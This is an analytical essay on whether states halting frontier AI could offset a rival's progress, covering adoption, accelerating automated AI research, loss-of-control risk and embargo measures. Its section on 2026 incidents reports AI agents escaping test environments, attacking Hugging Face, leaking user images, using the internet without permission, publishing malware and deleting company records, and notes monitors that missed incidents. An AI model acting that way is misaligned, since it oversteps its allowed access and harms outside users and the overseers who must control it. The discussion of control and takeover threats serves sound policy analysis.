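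Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why adoption takes so long in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the changes people and companies must make to use those products well. Rapid progress in methods doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages.

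Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors soon after Edison opened his first central power station, but for nearly 40 years electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Owners had put the motors into factories designed for steam. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines, gave workers more freedom and changed how they hired and trained them.

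Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. It raised labour productivity by between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent. They present this as a small effect, and it is small for a technology that people compare to electricity, but it is large compared with the gains in Sytsma's Tool World. If the top of the range is right, generative AI had already added more than a quarter of what he expects tools to add by 2045.

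If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a rival's better models would take decades to make it much richer, and the halting states could spend that time making better use of the AI they already have. But supporters of a halt would find them awkward allies, because they oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so a rival's army may adopt AI quickly even if its shops and hospitals don't.

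Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is already out of date. They wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared to be modest, but coding agents took over much of that work in early 2026. Software may be a special case, since programmers can test an agent's work within minutes and can adopt it without rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower adoption where errors have serious consequences. They point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies had to test each version safely before they could gather data on a larger scale.

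### China's AI Plus policy

China's government has made AI adoption a national goal. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) reported that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" guideline in August 2025. The guideline covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and global cooperation. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

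A related manufacturing plan includes selecting 1,000 companies as models for others and supporting open-source AI, according to CSET's English translation of *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

It will be hard to judge whether the policy has worked. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. An official could count a phone with an unused AI assistant towards the 70 per cent, or could count only things like a factory that agents help to run every day.

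Observers also disagree about how well China spreads technology in general. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China was far from being a scientific and technological superpower by this measure. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use, citing its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding spoke before AI Plus existed, so both could be right about their own time. But a country can install AI in many places without gaining much from it, as early factories did with electricity.

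### Which kind of halt could benefit?

Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry. A bank or a bus company can use a general language model but has no use for AlphaFold. In CSET's translation, the Chinese plan's 70 per cent target covers "intelligent agents" as well as smart devices. The case for adoption therefore supports a halt that keeps pre-halt models much more strongly than one that permits only narrow AI.

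Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality". On each higher rung, programmers need less effort to make a computer do something new. With machine learning, they could supply examples instead of writing all the rules. Large language models then made it fairly easy to build a translation program. A state with only narrow systems would have to go back down a rung and gather data for every new use. Large industries that can pay for their own systems might manage, but a small firm with an unusual problem would probably go without one.

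Such a state would also have to take away AI that people already use. By February 2026, about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, according to Pruet and colleagues. Companies that had reorganised their work around these models would have to change it back, so a narrow-only halt could begin with a fall in output.

Halting states that kept their old models would have more time before a rival's gains overtook theirs than the models' age suggests. If the old models raise productivity by 50 per cent in the 60 per cent of the economy that uses them, output rises by 30 per cent. If the rival's new models raise productivity by 200 per cent but are used in only 10 per cent of its economy, its output rises by 20 per cent. The halting states' gain stays larger until the rival uses its models in 15 per cent of its economy.

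These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how temporary the advantage could be. The rival doesn't need to match the halting states' adoption, and it can learn from their mistakes. Its newer agents may also need less human help to fit into an office.

A rival could even avoid the slow work of changing old companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see companies bring agents into existing organisations than have AI developers run separate "AI organizations" alongside them. A less cautious rival could found companies run by agents from the start, with no staff to retrain or old habits to change. These companies would still have to win customers and build factories, as did the owners of the first factories designed for electric motors.

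## How fast would the gap widen if rivals automate AI research?

AI companies can hand work to agents more easily than most companies, because their researchers mainly write code and run experiments on computers. That work also produces better AI. A rival that improves its AI research agents gets better agents for many kinds of work, and it can do the next round of research faster. A halting state that improves its drone guidance gets better drones, but its weather model and intrusion detectors don't improve.

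Narrow tools could therefore offset a rival's general AI in the first year of a halt and fail to do so in the fifth. In the first year, the halting states' old models are about as good as the rival's new ones, and narrow tools can cover much of the difference. If the rival's research keeps speeding up, by the fifth year its AI might improve as much in a few months as it did in the entire first year, while the halting states would still be improving their tools one by one.

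### The feedback loop

Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems doing AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The loop would work like this:

1. A company's best model writes the code for experiments, runs them and analyses the results.
2. The company finds better algorithms sooner. If one of them gives the same ability for half the computing, it is worth as much as doubling the company's chips.
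3. The company uses these algorithms to train its next model.
4. The next model does more of the research, and does it better.

Automating AI research may not keep speeding up progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, but each improvement takes one and a half times as much research as the one before. Each improvement then takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. If the first took 12 months, the next three would take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If this pattern continued, the rival would make infinitely many improvements within four years, so something else would have to slow it down. But if each improvement takes three times as much research as the last, the next three take about 18, 27 and 40 months, so progress slows even though each model doubles the speed of research.

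Computing power is another brake, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

speed of finding better algorithms = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same chips, nine times as much labour makes research only three times as fast. Model progress would speed up by less than that, because models also improve through bigger training runs. Suppose algorithms and bigger runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units without speeding up the growth in training runs, a company needs three units from algorithms, which takes nine times the labour.

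Cotra's estimate ranges from four to nine times, depending on the assumptions. She then raises it to about ten because Anthropic has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Agents also run on chips, so a company has to divide its chips between running experiments and running the agents that think them up.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a training run takes two months, agents that analyse the results in a minute save only the time between runs. Coding is only part of research, and Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. This is another case of Amdahl's law.

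### Has the loop started?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed roughly fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

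Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times.

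Anthropic is improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of that speed-up. If so, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

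Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes progress harder to measure.

A halting state would know much less about its rival than METR knew about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump in April. The continuing acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A rival with a secret programme could surprise a halting state even more.

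Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research went. Claude might have led many routine projects while people led the few that mattered most.

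OpenAI's data suggest a sharper acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of the company's models before reinforcement learning, a measure of how well they predict text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

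OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on far more chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break in similar terms. If gw is right, the sudden drop is poor evidence that AI is speeding up research.

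A sevenfold change in this measure also doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long reasoning. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He finds the measure excellent for forecasting a model's strength after this first stage, but it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning.

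### How many points behind?

Epoch AI's index gives a rough way to picture the gap. It sets its scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The table shows how many points behind the halting states would be if they froze their models when the rival's were equally good and the rival kept improving at a steady pace.

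| Rival's pace | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the trend (7 points a year) | 7 | 21 | 35 |
| The trend since 2024 (14 points a year) | 14 | 42 | 70 |
| 1.4 times the trend (about 20 points a year) | 20 | 59 | 98 |
| Twice the trend (28 points a year) | 28 | 84 | 140 |

A gap of 42 points is close to the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026. After three years at the ordinary pace, a halting state would be using models about as outdated as Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now. That model could help a programmer write code, but people wouldn't rely on it to do a day's work alone. Gaps of 84 or 140 points would put the rival's models so far beyond any Epoch AI has tested that we can't infer much from the numbers about what those models could do.

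The row for twice the trend is better read as a warning than a forecast, because METR found that Anthropic had doubled its own earlier pace, not that the whole industry had. METR's figure of 1.4 times for all developers would give about 20 points a year. Scores rose 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. However, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

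If the halting states started six months ahead at the ordinary pace, they would lead by about 7 points. At twice that pace, the rival would erase this lead in three months.

A rival short of chips would probably move more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China. In Cotra's simple model, a country with China's share and the same research labour would find better algorithms about 37 per cent as fast as one with the American share. It would also have smaller training runs and fewer agents to do the research.

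In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. A secret project would be even worse off, because about 99 per cent of the computing that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Later research could still reduce the number of chips needed, particularly if the rival was allowed to keep its existing chips.

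### What a point is worth

The index shows which models generally do better on tests, but it doesn't measure power. A model at 174 isn't 34 per cent more capable than one at 130, and a 10-point lead may matter a great deal in one field and not at all in another. Mythos, for example, was far better than an earlier Claude model at exploiting Firefox, but a similar gain in general ability wouldn't by itself let a navy find a submarine, because it would still need new sensors in the water.

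The tests also favour some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures after reasoning models arrived, but those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in these fields, so companies can train models on them by trial and error. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The index is therefore probably a better guide to a cyber gap than to a gap in diplomacy or campaign planning.

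A country's strength also depends on how many copies of a model it can run and what it connects them to. A halting state with twice as many chips as its rival could run twice as many agents, though older ones, if each agent needed the same computing power. That would help with checking millions of files for known types of flaw, but not with a problem that none of the old agents could solve.

### General models as toolmakers

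Falling behind in general AI would also slow the halting states' work on narrow AI. To build a tool that recognises a new kind of tank, engineers have to gather and label pictures, write training code, compare designs and find out why the tool fails in fog. General agents can already do much of this. They can also write training examples, as DeepSeek's model did for Nvidia's specialised programming models.

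Suppose a recognition tool takes 100 days of engineering and 30 days of field tests, and only the engineering can go faster. Suppose also that a pre-halt agent makes the engineering five times as fast, and the rival's newer agent makes it 25 times as fast.

| Who builds the tool | Engineering | Field tests | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers with narrow AI only | 100 days | 30 days | 130 days |
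| Engineers with a pre-halt agent | 20 days | 30 days | 50 days |
| Rival with a newer agent | 4 days | 30 days | 34 days |

In this invented example, the pre-halt agent provides most of the benefit. A state without one would need almost four times as long as the rival to respond to each new tank. The rival's advantage would be greater for software tools that don't need field tests, such as intrusion detectors.

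There is little direct evidence about how much general models speed up building narrow tools. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, for jobs including coding and reading the literature. This suggests scientists want both, but it doesn't show that language models helped make the specialised tools.

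Some important methods in narrow AI also came from research on other kinds of AI. AlphaFold 2 relies on attention, a technique first developed for machine translation, and AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, which became popular in image generators. A halting state that banned research into better general methods might miss the next technique that would improve its protein models, though it could copy the technique if the rival published it.

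The halt's own rules could make this loss worse. Training a tank detector is AI research. If the halting states banned agents from all AI research because inspectors couldn't tell one kind of research from another, they would also lose their best means of building tools.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Anthropic's acceleration may be a one-time event. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so the industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice. Anthropic might simply have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale a year later than OpenAI.

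METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025, but it thinks AI explains most of the speed-up now. Its reasons are in the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute yet. If nostalgebraist is right, the rows for 14 and 20 points a year are better guides than the one for 28, and there is less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those from Google's. A model that appears able to do a 33-hour job might therefore manage only a one-hour job inside OpenAI. If he is right, the rival's agents are less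 threatening, but the halting states' old agents are also less useful for repairing software or building tools.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects automation to take much longer than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research alone is the end of 2028.

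If Erdil's median is right, states that halted in 2027 would have about 13 years before a rival could automate everything. In that time, they could verify their most important software, replace old hospital equipment and build new missile launchers. They could also watch how the rival used each new model and adapt their tools before the next one arrived. Even in Sytsma's economic model, the economy with agents usually takes years to pull ahead.

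But the gap would widen even without a feedback loop. The 14-point trend began in 2024, when agents could do very little research, and three years at that rate would leave the halting states 42 points behind. Slow progress would make an offset easier to maintain, but the states would have to keep updating it. They also couldn't safely plan on Erdil's median alone, since he gives a one in five chance of an explosion before 2029, and a new submarine takes a decade or more to build.

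## Would a rival benefit from a general system it cannot control?

Most of the estimates so far assume that the rival's AI does what the rival wants. Sytsma's growth model does so explicitly. If the rival lost control of its AI, it might gain nothing from its lead, and the halting states would have no reason to match that lead.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one builds it, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His two main premises are that an AGI that escaped control could overthrow any government, including its maker's, and that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He adds that if one country races, others will too, and all of them will cut corners on safety.

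Tegmark points out that leading supporters of a race agree AGI could take over and deny only that they would lose control of their own. His pessimism about control comes partly from his research group's work since 2017. He also thinks research on controlling language models with other software built around them has barely begun. He wants a number for the risk before anyone builds AGI, like the failure rate for jet engines, which is below 0.0001 per cent per hour. A commenter objected that many methods of control are possible and only a few need to work. Tegmark replied that the commenter's own plan contained no proofs and put no limit on the risk.

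If Tegmark is right, the halting states' tools don't need to match the rival's AGI. But the tools wouldn't protect those states either, because an uncontrolled AGI would also threaten countries outside the rival's borders. He hopes the rival will stop too, since the Chinese Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that could overthrow it. Another commenter asked what he would advise if China's leaders clearly wanted AGI as fast as possible. He answered that leaders on both sides hadn't yet understood what they stood to lose. That answer doesn't address what happens if they never do.

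### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion without claiming that control is unlikely. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The case for racing rests on these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

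One danger is war, because a government that expected to end up at its rival's mercy might attack the rival's data centres first. Another is loss of control. A system would probably have to improve extremely fast to pull so far ahead of every army and every other AI, leaving its makers little time to develop controls. Its owner's army would be no defence against a system that could defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman also worry that the few people running the system could overpower the rest of their country. Their concern is American democracy, but a dictator would have as much reason to fear the head of his AI project.

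They model the choice as a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q points from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even a state that trusts its rival only a little should cooperate. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

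But if the rival is certainly racing, q is zero, and the same model gives a state 1 point for racing and 0 for holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a good argument for a treaty between states that can check on each other, but it gives a state that has stopped little reason to feel safe while its rival keeps racing.

The argument also applies only to a sudden leap to superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect other states to keep up by developing AI and spreading it through their economies. They think it plausible that several superhuman narrow systems could bring economic benefits similar to AGI's. Such systems would help the halting states a great deal, but those states could use only part of this strategy because they would have given up developing general AI.

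### Useful long before it is uncontrollable

Both arguments concern what happens once a rival has built a general system, but the rival can gain a lot while developing it. The table divides that development into four rough stages.

| The rival's AI | What the rival gains | What the halting states' tools can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does hours of work, with frequent checks | Faster programming and office work | Match much of it, especially with pre-halt models |
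| Does days of work and mostly obeys, with some costly accidents | New science, stronger cyberattacks, faster AI research | Offset some of it, if the states prepare early |
| Does most research by itself, and its owner can't reliably check what it is doing | Perhaps a decisive advantage, perhaps a disaster | Buy time |
| Can't be stopped by anyone | Nothing | Almost nothing |

The best public models of December 2026 mostly follow instructions but sometimes cause damaging accidents. Halting states need an offset most at this stage and the next, when the rival can still direct its AI against a power grid or an army. Once nobody can stop the AI, the quality of either side's drones will matter little.

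A race that eventually destroys the rival can also give it years of advantage first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival's chance of losing control is 1 per cent in the first year and doubles each year. It is then certain to lose control by the eighth year, but it has a 72 per cent chance of getting through the first five. Five years would be long enough to coerce a neighbour or steal its weapons designs, so the halting states would suffer coercion before they suffered the disaster.

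The rival might also stop before it lost control of its AI. If its leaders could see the danger coming, their best plan would be to build the most capable AI they could still control, then join the halt with a lead of several years. Under Tegmark's argument, they have no reason to stop sooner. He told one commenter that the US and China could both forge ahead with "increasingly powerful yet controllable tool AGI". A rival that managed this wouldn't be in a suicide race, and it could be far ahead of a state that had accepted MIRI's limits.

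### The incidents of 2026

It isn't clear that a rival would recognise when it should stop. The leading American companies had plenty of warnings in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds joined the attack. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected American and Australian government websites and some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

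OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and did so when it discovered the attack. It then paused part of its training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 20 September, an agent without permission to use the internet consulted a public chatbot during a test. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. That pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

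The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or about one point of progress on Epoch AI's index at the usual pace of 14 points a year. The true delay could be longer, because some work stayed suspended after training resumed, or shorter, because other research continued. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A rival that monitored all its agents this way would be able to run about 17 per cent fewer of them on the same chips. It could accept both the delay and the monitoring and still keep most of its lead.

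Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. One model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. Another took user data from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic describes the behaviour as reckless, and says the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. But it found that each model kept to its assigned task, worked alone and didn't try to hide what it had done.

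Such behaviour was rare, even in these tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a rival state that ran a million agents a day would have more than 40 such runs daily. Most of its agents would be doing ordinary work, where Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely, but its military hackers would give their agents much the same instructions as these tests did.

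Newer models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. That is a large improvement in a few months, but still far from the reliability of a jet engine. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring methods would have missed the worst incident. If owners can't always tell when today's models are misbehaving, they may get little warning when much more capable ones do.

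The companies made large gains during the same months. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem between the two pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it rated a critical cybersecurity risk. Demand for the model was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Five weeks after the second pause ended, OpenAI launched a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it lists on its *Safety* page.

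Persistence can make an agent both useful and dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on hard, open-ended problems for a long time. This helped it solve them, but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI's tests had missed some of this unwanted behavior, so the company withdrew the model, built new tests and safeguards, and returned it to limited use. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had since seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

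These events are poor evidence that a leading developer gains nothing from AI it can't fully control. The accidents were serious, but they delayed OpenAI by only weeks, and outsiders bore much of the harm. The accidents support Tegmark's view that control is lagging behind, since the safeguards OpenAI announced in August had failed by 20 September. A rival could repeatedly gain from a new model and repair the damage afterwards, until it built a model whose damage it couldn't repair.

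### When leaders disagree about the danger

Even American companies reacted differently to the incidents. OpenAI paused while Anthropic carried on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic thought a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry-wide slowdown on the day the company reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Siddiqui reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rival laboratories to join a voluntary pause. But OpenAI itself argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The Information's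 *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on a pace. Governments that distrust each other will probably find it even harder.

Disagreement about the risk also affects which state becomes the rival. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 30 per cent, and five governments estimate it at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If each will build the system only when its estimate is below 15 per cent, four will stop and the one that most underestimates the danger will continue. The rival in a halt is therefore likely to be overconfident. It may also be the state that spends least on monitoring and is least willing to pause after an accident.

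Warnings might not persuade such a government. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* describes leaders who expect to build AGI in a closed laboratory, study it there and decide whether to release it. If they are told it would be a terrifying weapon, they will want a copy to study before their enemies have one. They will slow down only if they believe it could escape from the laboratory. The 2026 incidents, in which agents got out of test environments, should help persuade them. But OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and resuming training, and a confident government could do the same.

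A halting state that thinks control is hard therefore faces the risk that the rival will use its AI against the state, and also that the AI will harm the state without the rival intending it. Some preparations reduce both risks. For example, well-patched software and offline backups make a hospital safer from an attack, whether or not anyone ordered it.

Nuclear deterrence is much less useful against accidents, because an AI that has escaped from its owners has no cities that retaliation could threaten. Accidents could also start a war. If thousands of a rival's agents attacked a power grid, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim might not believe the attack was an accident. No permitted tool could offset a rival's complete loss of control.

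### Fear of an obedient system

Some people worry more about AI that obeys its owner. According to Tegmark, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to lead in AI and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". A commenter, Noosphere89, suspects that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is considerably more likely than a disaster caused by AI itself. Many people who want their country to lead in AI seem to have this fear.

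Another commenter offers a way to separate the two fears:

P(lasting domination) = P(control holds) × P(lasting domination, if control holds)

Suppose two advisers agree that an obedient superintelligence would have a 60 per cent chance of leading to lasting domination. One thinks its makers have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, so she puts the risk of domination at 54 per cent and the risk of losing control at 10 per cent. The other thinks they have only a 20 per cent chance, so he puts the risk of domination at 12 per cent and the risk of losing control at 80 per cent. They will probably recommend opposite policies, although they disagree only about how hard control is.

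Leaders also have to decide which outcome is worse. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the US considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will build the system, because 10 per cent is less than 20. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

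If the rival is certain to build the system, the choice depends heavily on how much a race would increase the risk of losing control. Suppose that risk is 10 per cent if the rival works alone, and that a race would raise it to 30 per cent but guarantee that the halting state finished first. If extinction counts as 1 and domination by the rival as d, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.9d from staying out and 0.3 from racing. Staying out is better only if d is below about 0.22. If the race raised the risk to 70 per cent, staying out would be better if d was below about 0.67.

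Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that building AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it would be crazy, even for someone who thought dictatorship much more likely than extinction. He expects both superpowers to keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons while they develop controllable AI. His reply doesn't cover a rival that solves control and then goes on to build superintelligence.

Better control would therefore make a rival's lead more valuable. If the halting states published their safety research, they would reduce the chance of a disaster that killed everyone, but they would also help the rival get more use from its agents. They would probably still want to publish most of it, because they have some means of resisting a government that controls its AI but almost none of resisting an AI that nobody controls.

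## What could halting states do if permitted tools fell short?

The leading halt proposals don't rely on permitted tools alone to hold off a rival. They mostly aim to stop any rival from getting far ahead, so that the tools have only a small gap to cover. MIRI explains this in its reply to the concern that countries outside its treaty could keep building superintelligence. Its coalition would slow those countries down, penalize them for staying outside, and attack their projects as a last resort.

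### Holding outsiders back

The coalition's best option is to restrict the supply of AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the US, China and their close allies refused to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. A rival would keep the chips it had, but they would gradually wear out.

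An embargo alone would slow the rival a good deal but wouldn't stop it. Suppose a fifth of its chips fail each year while its algorithms become three times as efficient, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Its effective computing power would still multiply by 2.4 each year (0.8 × 3), and would stop growing only if algorithms improved by 25 per cent a year or less. If the rival could also triple its stock of chips each year, its effective computing power would grow ninefold. The embargo would also leave it fewer chips for experiments, which would probably slow its research. MIRI thinks a state short of computing power would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage with better algorithms.

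The rival couldn't easily use ordinary computers instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly link that many machines in secret. A rival that had openly rejected the halt wouldn't need secrecy, but it would still have to find several hundred million devices.

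MIRI's proposal would also stop people from helping the rival. Citizens of member states couldn't lawfully fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to work on safer topics, which would make them more expensive for a rival to hire.

Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised data centres for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and then impose wider sanctions. If those countries still moved towards superintelligence, it would escalate to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling their hardware.

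Some of these measures reduce the rival's lead, while others only reduce what the lead is worth.

| Measure | Effect on the rival's lead | Effect on what the lead is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding chips and chip-making machines | Slows training and research | Leaves fewer chips for running agents |
| Forbidding researchers to help | Slows research | None |
| Banning imports of the rival's AI services | Little, apart from lost research money | Cuts the rival's income |
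| Offering members supervised computing | None, but leaves fewer possible rivals | None |
| Trade sanctions | Little, unless they cover chips | Make the rival poorer |
| Sabotaging or seizing hardware | Delays or stops new models | Leaves fewer chips for running agents |
| Permitted tools and nuclear deterrence | None | Make attacks and threats less likely to succeed |

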